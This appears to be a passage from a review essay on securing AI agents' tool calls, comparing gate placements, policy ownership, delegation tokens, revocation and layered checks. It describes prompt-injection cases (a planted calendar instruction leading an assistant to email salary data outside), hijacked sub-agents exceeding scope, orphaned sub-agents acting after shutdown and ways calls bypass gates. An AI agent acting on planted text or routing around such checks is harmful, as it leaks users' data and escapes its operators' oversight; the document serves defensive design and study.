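OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models intended for deployment. It expanded automated monitoring of models' written reasoning. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

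These changes are sensible, but OpenAI was still introducing some of them in August, and METR's investigation didn't cover them. OpenAI's findings also give some support to using judge models. In preliminary tests on records of the incident, its automatic reviewer, which had not been running at the time, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. Tests on a known incident may overstate how well the reviewer works, but the result is a reason not to rely on the environment alone.

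### What tight limits cost and what they let through

One objection is that an agent restricted enough to be harmless can't do much useful work. For example, an assistant without access to email can't tell a meeting's organiser that the employee is running late. Just-in-time credentials can restore some of that usefulness, but something then has to decide whether each request for access is justified, which brings back the problems of rules and judge models.

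Anthropic's *Sandboxing* argues that limits can make agents more useful, because boundaries set in advance let Claude Code work without asking the user to approve each command. This is convincing for coding, where much of the work happens in one folder, but less so for an assistant whose job is to change other people's calendars, inboxes and records.

Tight limits also take time to set up and maintain. OpenAI reports that its work after the incident caused significant costs and delays to its research. Surapani and colleagues warn that heavy governance can push staff to create unregistered agents, which may run on shared keys and leave no record of who is responsible. An organisation that wants narrow credentials should make them the easiest kind to get, which Railway had not done.

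A harder objection to answer is that agents can also do harm through permitted channels. InfoQ reports that Anthropic revised its designs after failures along outgoing paths that it had permitted. Railway's MCP server offers only a specific set of tools, but an agent can still use one of them on the wrong project, so Abdelwahab goes too far in claiming that this limit means an agent can't "go rogue" through the server. The server also provides short-lived tokens and access to selected projects, which reduce the damage but don't make every permitted call correct.

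An organisation can limit what agents do through permitted channels by restricting recipients, amounts and the number of calls. But to stop the email to the wrong Maria, a check has to compare the recipient with the employee's request, which the sandbox, proxy and mail service don't normally receive.

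## Where a check can see enough and still stop the call

A check near the model has the best chance of catching the email to the wrong Maria, because the employee typed her request there. But it is also the easiest for a call to bypass by taking another route. Surapani and colleagues describe a trade-off in which moving a check closer to the resource, such as a mailbox or database, makes it harder to avoid but leaves it with less information about the task and why the agent made the call.

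The four views differ on where to place checks because their checks have different requirements. A judge model needs the user's request, so it works best near the model. Limits on the environment work at the operating system and inside services. A rule gate can go almost anywhere, but its rules can use only the facts available at that location.

### Six places for a gate

Surapani and colleagues identify at least six placements.

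| Placement | Information it normally has | What it can stop | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the model | The proposed tool's name and arguments | A proposed call before it leaves the agent | Calls by other routes bypass it, and it may not know the state of the resource |
| In the orchestrator | The task, the plan, earlier steps and sub-agents' calls | Any step, call or handoff that the framework manages | It covers only agents that run on that framework |
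| Around each tool | The tool and its exact arguments | Calls with forbidden recipients, amounts or file paths | It misses side effects hidden inside the tool and rarely knows the task |
| At a gateway | The service, object, operation and token | Calls to any service behind the gateway | It may not know the task or whether outside text prompted the call |
| At the operating system | Files, processes and network connections | Changes to the machine and connections to banned servers | It can't tell whether a permitted email or payment suits the task |
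| Inside the service | The record, the operation and the caller's credential | Any operation on the service's own data, by whatever route | It often knows only who holds the credential |

Amazon Bedrock Agents is a managed platform for running agents. Surapani and colleagues conclude from its documentation that every call passes through Amazon's permission system, which checks both the action and the resource. But the agent runs under a role that doesn't identify the person it is working for, so the check can't take that person's request into account.

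A gate far from the agent can still receive context about the call. Google's gateway check, for example, receives the conversation history. But a description of the task has to come from a trustworthy source rather than the agent itself, such as software that recorded the employee's request before the model read any outside content.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) argues that the same gate is equally secure in a library inside the application, in a proxy on the same machine or at a central gateway, as long as every call with side effects passes through it and the policy stays outside the model. This is probably right, but it doesn't help much in choosing where to put the gate, because the placements differ in how easily an organisation can ensure that every such call passes through it.

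The paper's tests used only the library. In one, a scripted model output contained a call to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. Without a gate, LangChain, a common agent framework, made the change. The gate blocked it because the new account wasn't on a list of verified accounts. That rule needs only the call's argument and a trusted list, so it should work equally well at a gateway. Placement matters more when the right decision depends on what the user asked for.

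### The calendar request from instruction to audit record

Surapani and colleagues trace the calendar example through a system in which the gate has both the delegated scope and the provenance labels:

1. The employee asks the assistant to summarise the week's meetings. The system records a scope that allows it to read one calendar for one week. The scope includes no permission to send or change anything.
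2. The assistant asks for the list of meetings. The call is within the scope, and the employee's own instruction prompted it, so the gate allows it.
3. The calendar returns the invitations, including the one with the planted instruction. The system labels their text untrusted. There is no call to decide on yet.
4. The assistant proposes reading the employee's salary from the personnel system. The gate denies the call because it is outside the scope and its arguments come from untrusted text.
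5. The assistant proposes an email to the outside address. The gate denies this too, because the employee didn't delegate permission to send email and untrusted text may not trigger such an action.
6. The gate records the attempted call, the rule that applied, the sources that influenced the call and the outcome, with sensitive details removed. It links the record to the employee's session and to the previous record by a cryptographic fingerprint, so later tampering is detectable.
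7. The employee sees a readable account of the denied email. She can confirm the denial, approve the call once or allow a narrower version.

The gate needs an accurate scope, which is harder to get than it looks in step 1. If the employee had also asked the assistant to email the summary to her manager, the scope would have to include email. The gate would then need a rule about recipients, or the label on the invitation, to stop the second email.

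Step 7 gives the attacker another chance, because the employee could approve the email by mistake. Surapani and colleagues would show her the recipient, the kind of data, the sources that influenced the request and the scope she originally granted. This is much better than just asking her to "allow this action", but many volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study still approved unsafe actions even when they had a good explanation. If a stranger's text prompted the email, making the employee start a new request would be safer.

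### The same email at each placement

If the denial at step 4 fails, the assistant has the salary and proposes the final email. A useful gate must stop this email but allow those the employee requests, such as a note telling an organiser at another company that the employee is running late. It must also deal with a sub-agent whose code contacts the mail server directly.

The table extends Surapani and colleagues' example to all six placements and to both of these complications.

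| Placement | Can it tell the planted email from a requested one? | Does it check an email that code sends straight to the mail server? |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the model | Only if other software supplies the request or the source of the text | No |
| In the orchestrator | Yes, if it has the request and the provenance labels | No |
| Around the email tool | No, though it can block all outside recipients | No |
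| At a gateway | Not without trustworthy information about the task | Only if the network forces traffic through it |
| At the operating system | No | Yes, but only as a connection to allow or block |
| Inside the mail service | Not without trustworthy information about the task | Yes |

No placement is good at both giving a check enough information and letting it stop the call, so Surapani and colleagues recommend layers. The orchestrator's gate would make the decision that depends on the task, and the service would check any call that bypassed the gate. They overstate a little when they claim that a check inside the service can guarantee the refusal of such a call. The service will certainly check the email, but will refuse it only if one of the service's rules forbids it.

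Combining two of the weaker placements can help a lot. If the sandbox blocks every connection except the one to the gateway, the sub-agent's code can't reach the mail server directly. The gateway still needs information about the task, but it is much harder to bypass. This is also a practical way to meet the condition in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* that every call must pass through the gate.

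The calendar trace is an example in a narrative review, which reports no experiment that runs the same attacks against all six placements. The example shows that the outcome can depend on where the gate is, but not how often this happens in practice.

*Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) tested an MCP gateway that hides tools an agent isn't authorised to use and checks authorisation again when the agent makes a call. Without the gateway, unauthorised tool use ranged from 48.5% to 68.5% across three models. A prompt that listed the permitted tools and prohibited the others failed to block up to 37% of adversarial attempts. With the gateway, the rate of unauthorised tool use was 0%.

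This is further evidence against relying on prompts, but it doesn't show that a gateway is better than a gate elsewhere. The test also covered only which tools an agent may use, not what it does with them. The result assumes that the service issuing the agent's credentials is trustworthy and that nobody has tampered with the list of tools.

### One central gateway and one policy

Where a gate runs and who writes its rules are separate choices, though organisations often make them together. At one extreme, a platform team runs a single gateway and writes all the rules. At the other, each team that builds an agent or runs a service has its own gates and rules.

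The argument for central control is mostly about coverage and consistency. Parwani (2026), in *From Guardrails to Governance*, argues that companies should use central controls for agents, as they already do to protect databases and other systems. A shared control layer can apply one rule to every agent, whatever its framework, and staff can change the rule without rewriting each agent. It also gives investigators one record of what happened. Parwani is head of product for AI security at a vendor, and the article offers no data.

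A more detailed proposal comes from Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*. They work for SuperAgentX AI, which sells agent software. At the centre of their design is a "policy kernel", which intercepts important events from agents, tools and workflows before they take effect. It translates each event into a standard request that names who is acting, the action, the resource and the context. It then applies the function:

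Eval(q, Π) = (d, Γ)

Here q is the request and Π is the full set of policies. The decision d is Allow, Deny or Approve, where Approve means a person must authorise the action. Γ is a list of obligations, such as writing an audit record or removing personal data. If rules conflict, Deny overrides Approve and Approve overrides Allow. The kernel denies any request that no rule covers.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent at a gas terminal is allowed to stop a transfer immediately when validated sensors detect a leak, but it needs the control room supervisor's approval to restart the transfer. This policy is sensible because an unnecessary stop is usually much less dangerous than a mistaken restart, and a central team can apply the same policy at every terminal.

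The evidence for UPA comes from tests of its decision engine, which gave the expected answer in all nine basic test cases. The median decision took about 3.1 milliseconds with 1,000 rules and 17.2 milliseconds with 5,000. With 5,000 rules, the slowest 5% of decisions took more than 108 milliseconds. On a benchmark of 1,400 scenarios from seven industries, 94.1% of the engine's decisions were accurate, so about 83 were wrong. This figure doesn't separate harmful actions that the kernel allowed from legitimate ones that it stopped.

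These results suggest that central rules can be fast enough for many uses, but they don't show that central control is safer. The engine tests included no attacker trying to get around the kernel and no comparison with gates that separate teams own.

The translation step could also undermine the fixed rules. In UPA's current version, a language model turns an employee's request into an action and a resource. If it turns "delete the draft" into a request to read the draft, the kernel will apply the wrong rule even if it works correctly. Raghav and colleagues reduce this risk by giving the model only the employee's own words and having trusted software add her identity. They present one successful translation and acknowledge needing a much larger test.

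A central gateway can also become a bottleneck or a single point of failure. UPA handled at most about 238 decisions a second in a test with 1,000 rules. Adding Presidio, a tool that finds and removes personal data, increased the average delay by about 2.4 seconds. If a mandatory add-on like this stops responding, it can hold up every agent that depends on it. Raghav and colleagues leave a distributed version to future work.

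### Gates that each team owns

The best reason to let teams own their gates is that they know their own work. A personnel team probably knows which payroll changes are routine and which need a phone call first. A platform team responsible for hundreds of tools is unlikely to know this, so it may write rules that are too broad or that block ordinary work. Local gates also limit the damage from an outage or a badly written rule, since the other teams' gates keep working.

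The disadvantage is that teams will solve the same problem differently. One may block salary data in emails sent outside the organisation while another forgets to, and an attacker only needs to find one email tool without the rule. Separate logs also make it harder to follow a task that passes through several teams' agents.

Checks within a single agent system can still cover several stages of its work. Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues (2026), in *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents*, describe such an arrangement in CUGA, IBM's open-source agent. It has five kinds of policy:

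- Intent Guard ends a forbidden request before the agent starts planning.
- Playbook adds step-by-step instructions to the agent's prompt.
- Tool Guide adds advice and warnings to tool descriptions.
- Tool Approval scans the code the agent has written and pauses before a sensitive tool runs, so that a person can decide.
- Output Formatter changes the form of the final answer.

Only Intent Guard and Tool Approval can stop a tool call. Playbook and Tool Guide give the model better instructions, which it may still fail to follow.

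The later check is useful because an attacker can disguise what a request is for, but the agent's code still has to call the tool. In one demonstration, a user asks CUGA to delete every contact in a customer database, and Intent Guard blocks the request. In a hypothetical next step, an attacker has reworded the request and got past Intent Guard. The agent writes code to delete a database, but Tool Approval pauses the code before it runs.

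CUGA's results measure task completion. On 27 customer-care tasks from health insurance, the policies raised the success rate of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, from 75% to 100%. On 26 back-office tasks, they raised it from 49.2% to 82.3%. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 also improved on both benchmarks, by 15 to 37.7 percentage points.

A further test on the back-office tasks varied the number of policies. GPT-OSS-120B completed 46.2% of the tasks with no policies, 71.8% with two and 78.2% with five. It improved by declining questions it couldn't answer, avoiding unreliable services and using tools in the right order. This is good evidence that policies can make an agent more useful, which gives teams a reason to adopt them. But the benchmarks contain few tasks, and task success doesn't measure how many attacks the gates would stop.

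CUGA's checks have access to the request, the plan and the code because they are all part of one runtime. For the same reason, the checks don't cover an agent that another team runs on different software. Even within CUGA, code that contacts a service directly might get past a scan that looks for calls to known tools.

### Splitting the ownership of policy

An organisation can write policy centrally and enforce it in many places. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) recommends this separation, with hooks wherever a check is needed. A hook is a point in the software where developers can attach a check without rebuilding the application.

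*AgentGuard* (2026) describes a small client that developers can add to each agent with about ten lines of code. The client intercepts a tool call, sends the details to a central server and carries out the server's decision. The server can apply fixed rules or refer the call to a language model or a person. Because the client runs inside the agent, the server has more information about the task than an ordinary gateway would. However, the system covers only agents whose developers have installed the client, and an attacker who controlled an agent's software might be able to remove the client.

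Data owners should also have a say in the rules. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the data's owner sets the maximum access and that the policy for a particular agent can only reduce it. For example, the personnel department could let any assistant read the salary record of the employee it is working for. The developers of a calendar assistant could remove that access, but they couldn't extend it to anyone else's record.

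Millstone and colleagues prove that, under stated conditions, an agent's policy can't exceed the owner's maximum and that the order in which rules match doesn't affect the result. This avoids Progent's problem, where explicit permissions override narrower restrictions. UPA, by contrast, combines all its policies into one set, where a new Allow rule can open access that no earlier rule covered. An owner who wants a firm maximum therefore has to write explicit Deny rules.

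The researchers tested their whole system with four models on simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, which companies use to track work and support requests. In 20 of the tasks, the attacker adapted to the agent's responses. Because the researchers compared agents with and without the full set of controls, the test can't isolate the benefit of giving data owners the final say.

Even so, splitting ownership this way seems better than making one team responsible for all the policy. Data owners know who should have access, and an agent's developers know how much access a task needs. The platform team can run the gateway, keep the audit records and check that each agent stays within the owners' limits. But Surapani and colleagues point out that the people who run tools would bear much of the cost of detailed checks, while others would get the benefits of accountability. They compare this with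 the slow adoption of email authentication.

Unregistered tools are a problem no matter who owns the policy. If an employee connects an assistant to the company's mail with her own key, the assistant may bypass both the central gateway and her team's gates. The mail service will still check the call, but the call may appear to come from her. Surapani and colleagues recommend an inventory that records which tools each agent can call, what data can influence it, which sub-agents it can create and who is accountable. A platform team is well placed to maintain this inventory if registering a tool is quick.

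### Official guidance in 2026

On 1 May, six national cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States released joint guidance on AI agents (CISA, 2026). The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) groups the risks under privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability.

In a summary, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advises organisations to introduce agents gradually and limit them to low-risk tasks. It also recommends strict limits on privileges, continuous monitoring, strong identity management and human oversight. In July, it suggested live monitoring, records of agents' actions and a way to interrupt or halt them. This advice is sound, but an organisation could follow it with gates in any of the six places.

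Standards work is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* reports that the proposed project could use access rules based on attributes of the agent, the resource and the situation. The project would focus on organisations that can monitor and control their own agents, so unregistered agents may fall outside it. The concept paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), which describes a conference session scheduled for 10 November on NIST's next steps.

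For now, organisations have to decide for themselves where to place enforcement. Surapani and colleagues reviewed the relevant standards and drafts as of mid-August 2026 and found none that sets a standard place for it. They also note that the EU's AI Act requires traceability and human oversight for high-risk systems but doesn't prescribe an architecture.

### A test that would settle placement

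A good test would move one gate through the six placements while keeping the agents, tasks and rules the same. Researchers would test each placement twice, once with the information normally available there and once with a trustworthy record of the user's request. Otherwise, they couldn't tell whether a gate did badly because of its placement or because it lacked information.

The attacker should know where the gate is and be able to try again after a refusal, and at least one sub-agent should have a second route to the same tool. The tasks should include legitimate calls that look like attacks, such as the note to an outside organiser. For each placement, the researchers would measure:

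- the share of consequential calls that reach the gate at all;
- the miss rate and the false alarm rate;
- the delay for each call;
- the number of calls that need a person's approval.

Surapani and colleagues sketch five scenarios that could be part of this test, including the calendar attack and a sub-agent that writes outside its assigned folder. They would specify the correct decision for each call in advance. They also want researchers to report false alarms alongside successful attacks.

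If a gateway with a record of the request did as well as the orchestrator's gate, the orchestrator would lose its main advantage. If most harmful calls got through because they never reached the gate, organisations should prioritise network limits and service checks over better rules. If distant gates stopped many legitimate calls even with the record, the case for a judge near the model would be stronger.

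Researchers need a longer study in real organisations to learn who should own policy. They could compare departments under central and shared ownership over several months, counting unregistered tools, contradictory rules and the days it takes to correct a bad rule.

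## Whether authority shrinks when agents delegate to agents

Even a well-placed gate can produce the wrong result if the limits on a task are not passed along with the task. The user gives those limits to the orchestrator, but the sub-agent that makes the final tool call may never receive them.

### How a request to read invoices becomes a payment

In the invoice case from Surapani and colleagues, the user asked only for a summary, but the orchestrator sent an outsider's payment request to a finance sub-agent without passing on the read-only limit. The payment service sent the money because the sub-agent's credential was valid.

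Agents would be less likely to drop the limit if handoffs had a fixed format. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend such formats over free text in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, and a required permissions field would suit this case. But they also note that developers generally don't train models to question the authority behind an instruction, so something outside the sub-agent's model has to enforce the limit.

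### What attenuation requires

Attenuation is the rule that delegated scope may shrink but never grow. If S₀ is the scope that the user grants within the organisation's policy, and Sᵢ is the scope of the i-th agent in the chain, then

Sₙ ⊆ … ⊆ S₂ ⊆ S₁ ⊆ S₀

In the invoice case, S₀ includes reading invoices but not making payments. The finance sub-agent's delegated scope therefore can't include payments, however the orchestrator words its request.

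A rule that agents may delegate only a subset of their own authority doesn't guarantee that authority shrinks, because every set is a subset of itself. An orchestrator that passes on its whole scope obeys the rule, even if the subtask needs only a fraction of it. *DelegateGuard* (2026) describes the fault to avoid as a subtask that inherits more authority than it needs and keeps it for too long. A subset test can't detect this fault, because somebody must first work out what the subtask needs.

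Attenuation also fails if the sub-agent can fall back on permissions of its own. The finance sub-agent may have a standing payment credential that never came from the orchestrator, so narrowing the orchestrator's token wouldn't affect it. A gate should allow a call c only if

c ∈ Sₙ ∩ Pₙ

where Pₙ is everything that the agent may do in any task. The finance sub-agent's Pₙ includes payments, but its Sₙ doesn't, so the gate would refuse this one.

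### Booking a flight for $847

In another example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an orchestrator to book the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday. The orchestrator hands the job to a booking sub-agent that can search for flights and make payments. The delegated scope allows a charge of up to $1,500 for a flight to Tokyo on that date. The sub-agent finds a fare of $847 and proposes to charge the user's stored card.

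That charge is clearly within the scope, but some variations on it are less straightforward.

| Proposed charge | Does the scope allow it? |
|---|---|
| $847 for the Tokyo flight | Yes |
| $1,600 for a Tokyo flight | No, it exceeds the limit |
| $847 for a flight to Osaka | No, the destination is wrong |
| $1,450 for a Tokyo flight when the cheapest is $847 | Yes, although the user asked for the cheapest |
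| A second charge of $847 for the same flight | Only if the $1,500 limit applies to each charge, since the total is $1,694 |

The Osaka flight is harder to stop than it looks in the table, because the payment call in the example contains only an amount, a card and a merchant. The payment service therefore can't check the destination. Either the booking details have to accompany the payment, or another gate has to check the booking.

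The orchestrator could prevent the $1,450 charge by narrowing the scope again after the search, to one charge of at most $847 to that airline. But this limit would be only as reliable as the search results it was based on.

### What a delegation token must carry

A service can enforce these limits only if the token sent with the call includes them in a form that software can check.

| Part of the token | In the flight example | What can happen without it |
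|---|---|---|
| Chain of principals | The user, the organisation, the orchestrator and the booking sub-agent | Nobody can trace the charge to the user |
| Task | Book a flight to Tokyo next Tuesday | The sub-agent uses the token for another job |
| Limits | One charge of at most $847 to the chosen airline | The sub-agent can charge any amount |
| Expiry | A few minutes, or sooner if the user cancels | The token still works after the job is over |
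| Intended recipient | The payment service | Another service that receives the token can reuse it |

The issuer should also tie the token to the sub-agent's identity, so that a thief can't use a copy from another machine.

### What existing tokens supply

OAuth token exchange, a standard published in 2020, lets software trade one token for another to use further down the chain. The new token can record who is acting on whose behalf. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) compared nine standards and token designs with eight security requirements in *Delegation Without Trust*. They rated token exchange as fully able to record the chain but only partly able to enforce attenuation. Surapani and colleagues add that it doesn't supply a shared vocabulary for tasks, so the booking agent and the payment service would still have to agree on how to express "one flight to Tokyo".

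Capability tokens are better at attenuation. A macaroon, a design from 2014, builds each new limit into the token's signature:

sig₀ = HMAC(K, id)

sigᵢ₊₁ = HMAC(sigᵢ, limitᵢ₊₁)

HMAC is a function that combines a key and a message into a code that nobody can compute without the key. K is the issuer's secret and id identifies the token. To add a limit of $847, the orchestrator computes a new signature using the current one as the key, and passes on only the new one. The sub-agent can add more limits in the same way, but it can't remove the $847 limit because it doesn't have the earlier signature. A service that has K can check the token by recomputing the whole chain of signatures.

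*CAPMAS* (2026) uses macaroons so agents can narrow permissions at each handoff without contacting the issuer. This suits systems that create many sub-agents quickly.

In *AgentCap* (2026), each delegating agent signs its own handoff. Rules set which types of agent may delegate to which others and how long the chain may get. The system treats a request for wider authority as malformed. To check a token, it works back from the last agent to the original grant. At each step it verifies the signature, compares the scope with the one before and checks for revocation, and if any check fails, the whole chain is invalid.

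These designs can protect a limit from tampering, but the service must also be able to interpret the limit to enforce it. If the payment service can't interpret destinations, a signed limit on them won't prevent the Osaka flight booking.

### The July 2026 revision of MCP

The current MCP revision uses OAuth to control access to tool servers. According to Surapani and colleagues, clients must now name the intended server in each token request, which makes it harder to reuse a calendar token at a payment server. Clients must also check who issued a token. If a token's permissions are too narrow, the client can ask for more, which is called step-up authorisation.

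These improvements are useful but cover only the hop from a client to a server. The revision doesn't require permissions to shrink between agents or carry the user's task or the chain of principals. An MCP server could therefore receive a valid token for the invoice payment.

Step-up authorisation can also make permissions accumulate. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, says clients should keep the scopes they requested earlier when they ask for new ones. An agent that starts by reading invoices and later gains permission to pay one then holds both permissions. Unless something narrows its token, it may pass both to the next sub-agent.

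Many servers may lack even the basic protections. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional and covers only connections over HTTP, not servers that communicate through a local program's input and output. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey of 7,973 live remote MCP servers in which more than 40% exposed tools without any authentication. The survey also tested 119 servers that used OAuth, and all of them had at least one authentication flaw.

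### Three configurations compared

Surapani and colleagues rated three configurations against their own requirements. They based the ratings for MCP and Amazon Bedrock Agents on published documentation. The third configuration, a workflow between two organisations, is an illustration because they found no documented example.

| | MCP with OAuth, one organisation | Amazon Bedrock Agents | Workflow between two organisations |
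|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Partial: the token doesn't identify the human | Substantial: calls trace to the agent's role but not to the human | None: each side verifies only its immediate partner |
| Attenuation | None: nothing narrows authority between agents | None: a second agent runs on permissions granted to the role | None: the receiver can't verify that the scope has shrunk |
| Expiry and revocation | Substantial: tokens expire, but not when the task ends | Substantial: credentials are short-lived, with the same gap | None: revocation doesn't reach the other organisation |
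| Runtime enforcement | Substantial: the server checks each token and its scope, but not the arguments | Substantial: Amazon checks the action and resource on every call | None: each side applies its own rules, with no shared decision |

The "substantial" ratings for revocation seem too high, because both systems rely mostly on tokens expiring. If the traveller cancels her booking, a token with ten minutes left may still work. The rating for MCP's enforcement also conflicts with the review's statement elsewhere that MCP authorisation doesn't address runtime enforcement. The server can check that a token covers payments, but not that a particular payment belongs to the task.

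The review finds that all three configurations fail to reduce authority when agents delegate, because agents pass along a credential but not a task. An organisation could combine MCP's scopes with Bedrock's identity checks and logs, and add a gate that examines arguments and earlier steps. A single agent with a fixed set of tools needs much less of this because it has no other agent to delegate to.

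### A broker that confines hijacked sub-agents

Dantuluri and Sundi assume that an attacker controls everything an agent's model produces. A system passes their test only if the hijacked agent can't exceed the authority explicitly delegated to it. They consider four threats: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an agent that gains extra permissions, and a compromised sub-agent with too much access.

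They first built a system to represent common practice, in which every agent shares one broad credential and the model decides what it may do. All four attacks succeeded against it. They then examined MCP and three widely used agent frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen. They ran the attacks only on LangGraph, using a script in place of the model. For CrewAI and AutoGen they inspected the code, and for MCP they read the specification.

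By default, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen provided none of the eight protections on the researchers' list. This isn't exactly a defect, because none of them is presented as an authorisation system, but developers have to add the protections themselves. MCP provided partial protection, though its exact ratings are less reliable because two of the paper's tables are inconsistent about its support for key rotation, revocation and audit.

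The researchers' remedy is a broker, a program that sits between agents and tools:

1. Each agent proves its identity to the broker.
2. The broker turns the user's permission into a token.
3. At each handoff, the broker issues a new token that is narrower, short-lived and usable only by the receiving agent.
4. The broker checks the token's signature, holder, limits and revocation status on every tool call, without consulting a model.
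5. When somebody revokes a token, the broker also rejects every token derived from it.

The broker stopped all four threats and 11 attacks on its own design, such as removing a limit or using the child of a revoked token. It accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 random delegations, a compromised sub-agent could reach all 8,100 possible actions with the shared credential, but an average of only 1.5 with the broker. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop.

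The drop from 8,100 to 1.5 mostly confirms that the code enforces its own limits, because the test gave the shared credential access to everything and the broker's tokens access only to the subtask. The 11 targeted attacks are better evidence. In a further test, an attacker with a stolen token could use it by also presenting the victim's identity, so the broker's protection depends on the system that identifies agents.

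Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on similar principles, and they haven't released the broker's code. They tested it without a live model, so the results don't show whether an orchestrator would request suitably narrow tokens or whether the agents could still finish their work. The design would still stop the invoice payment, as long as the payment service accepted calls only through the broker.

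### Sub-agents that outlive their supervisor

Delegated authority also has to end when the task does. Reid and colleagues describe a supervisor agent that starts several sub-agents and then shuts down, leaving them running unsupervised. In the flight example, the user might cancel the trip and stop the orchestrator, but the booking sub-agent could still buy the ticket a minute later.

They suggest three controls for orphaned sub-agents:

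- A supervisor that shuts down should send a shutdown signal to its sub-agents, and they should pass it on to theirs.
- Each agent should have a maximum lifespan, in case the signal never arrives.
- The platform should cap the number of sub-agents, their rate of calls and the resources they use.

Shutting down the agents doesn't cancel their credentials, which an attacker may have copied. Revoking the credentials is just as important, and the revocation has to reach every service that accepts them. The broker handles this easily because every call passes through it. Tokens that agents can narrow without contacting the issuer are harder to revoke, because a service that verifies them offline will keep accepting a revoked token until it receives an updated revocation list or the token expires. Short expiry times therefore limit the damage.

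Surapani and colleagues propose a good test of revocation. A user lets an agent query a database for an hour but cancels that permission after 45 minutes. The agent tries again at minute 50, possibly with a saved credential. The system should refuse that query but allow all legitimate queries made before minute 45. The test should also include a query that is already running when the user cancels, since refusing new calls won't stop it.

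### Delegation between organisations

The available controls depend on who governs the agents, according to an analytical framework that Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute wrote for Australia's industry department. They based it on published research and consultations with industry, not on an experiment. One organisation can require authority to shrink with each delegation among its agents, and can shut any of them down. Several organisations need a shared agreement and shared systems to do the same, and agents on the open internet may have neither.

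They also found that companies rarely connect agents deliberately across business functions, though coding tools already create sub-agents. Much of the research on long delegation chains is therefore ahead of current practice. But an organisation may deal with outside agents without realising it, for example when a customer uses one to contact its service desk.

In one example, a company authorises its procurement agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware. The agent negotiates with a supplier's agent for several days. Meanwhile, a manager notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's access system. The procurement agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above $10,000. The company can't simply undo the deal and has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

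A signed token could weaken the buyer's position here. If the token stated a limit of $20,000 and hadn't expired, the supplier would have good evidence that the company had authorised the purchase. The agent should check its current authority immediately before committing. Reid and colleagues also suggest a cooling-off period before the transaction becomes final.

Attenuation also requires the two organisations to agree on what their terms mean. If the first organisation's agent uses a field called "authorised" to mean permission to negotiate, and the second's reads it as permission to buy, the second agent will assume more authority than the first meant to give it.

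Tracing a mistake is harder too, because each company keeps its own logs. Reid and colleagues recommend a shared identity system and tamper-evident records in which each participant signs for its own agents' actions. They point out that a signature commits a company to its account of what happened but doesn't prove that the account is true.

### A valid chain can carry a bad request

Signed chains have a limitation that Surapani and colleagues call the intent gap. A signature proves that the holder of a key passed on authority, but a model then chooses the particular payment or email to pursue a general goal, so the signature doesn't prove that the user wanted that action. They conclude that more cryptography can't close this gap.

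*DelegateGuard* proves a related limit. A monitor that ignores the content and quantity of data can't prevent a leak to a destination that the agent may use and outsiders can observe. Suppose a sub-agent may post invoice totals on a portal that suppliers can read. Even with every token in the chain valid, a planted instruction could lead it to post the company's bank details there instead.

Supporters of attenuation can reply that it limits what a bad request can do even if the request goes undetected. The invoice payment fails because the user granted only read permission, whether or not the payment request was made in good faith. *DelegateGuard* also finds that attenuation limits leaks to destinations outside the scope, growth in an agent's authority and the reuse of revoked tokens. Checks on content also need a sound delegation chain. Dantuluri and Sundi argue that a policy engine that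 reaches the right decision about a forged credential still authorises the wrong party.

This reply is convincing when the scope is narrow, but much less so for a request like "sort out my invoices", which could legitimately include payments. The system then needs provenance labels or a judge model to assess the particular payment, or a person to approve it. Surapani and colleagues would require fresh approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders.

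Somebody also has to set the original scope. The traveller asked for the cheapest flight and never mentioned a $1,500 limit. If a model works out the limit from her request, text that manipulates the model could widen the scope before anyone signs the first token. Each later token would then correctly narrow a scope that was too wide to begin with. Surapani and colleagues mention pre-approved templates for common tasks as one option. A template for summarising an inbox could grant only permission to read. Templates are less flexible than a scope written for each request, but staff can check them in advance.

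### An experiment on attenuation

Dantuluri and Sundi leave testing with a live model for future work. A convincing test would give agents the same tasks under three arrangements: a shared credential, token exchange with optional narrowing of permissions, and tokens whose permissions must narrow at every handoff. The delegation chains should range from one to at least four handoffs, and some should cross organisations.

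One task could come from Surapani and colleagues. A sub-agent researching a report is allowed to save files in one folder but tries to write elsewhere. The system should allow writes to that folder and block the write outside it. Other tasks should include attacks that stay within the delegated scope, such as the $1,450 ticket, because attenuation alone can't stop them.

Inspecting the tokens wouldn't be enough, because a sub-agent may have other credentials. The researchers should collect every credential that each sub-agent can use and try every possible action directly against the services. They would then measure:

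- how often an agent can do something that the agent above it couldn't delegate;
- how many actions each sub-agent can reach, compared with how many its subtask needs;
- how many legitimate tasks the agents complete;
- how long calls keep succeeding after a revocation, including calls by orphaned sub-agents.

Attenuation would hold in practice if no agent gained authority at any handoff, even in the longest chains, and the agents still completed most of their work. The researchers should also repeat the measurements after several months of ordinary use. If narrow tokens keep interrupting their work, staff may grant much broader scopes from the start. Each handoff could then pass the subset test even though the sub-agents had far more access than they needed.

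## Whether stacked checks fail independently

A narrow token can't stop a bad request that stays within its scope, so organisations usually add other checks, such as a rule gate on the email tool and a judge model that reads each call. Each check is a layer. If any layer can stop a call, a harmful call gets through only when every layer misses it. The joint miss rate is the share of harmful calls that every layer misses.

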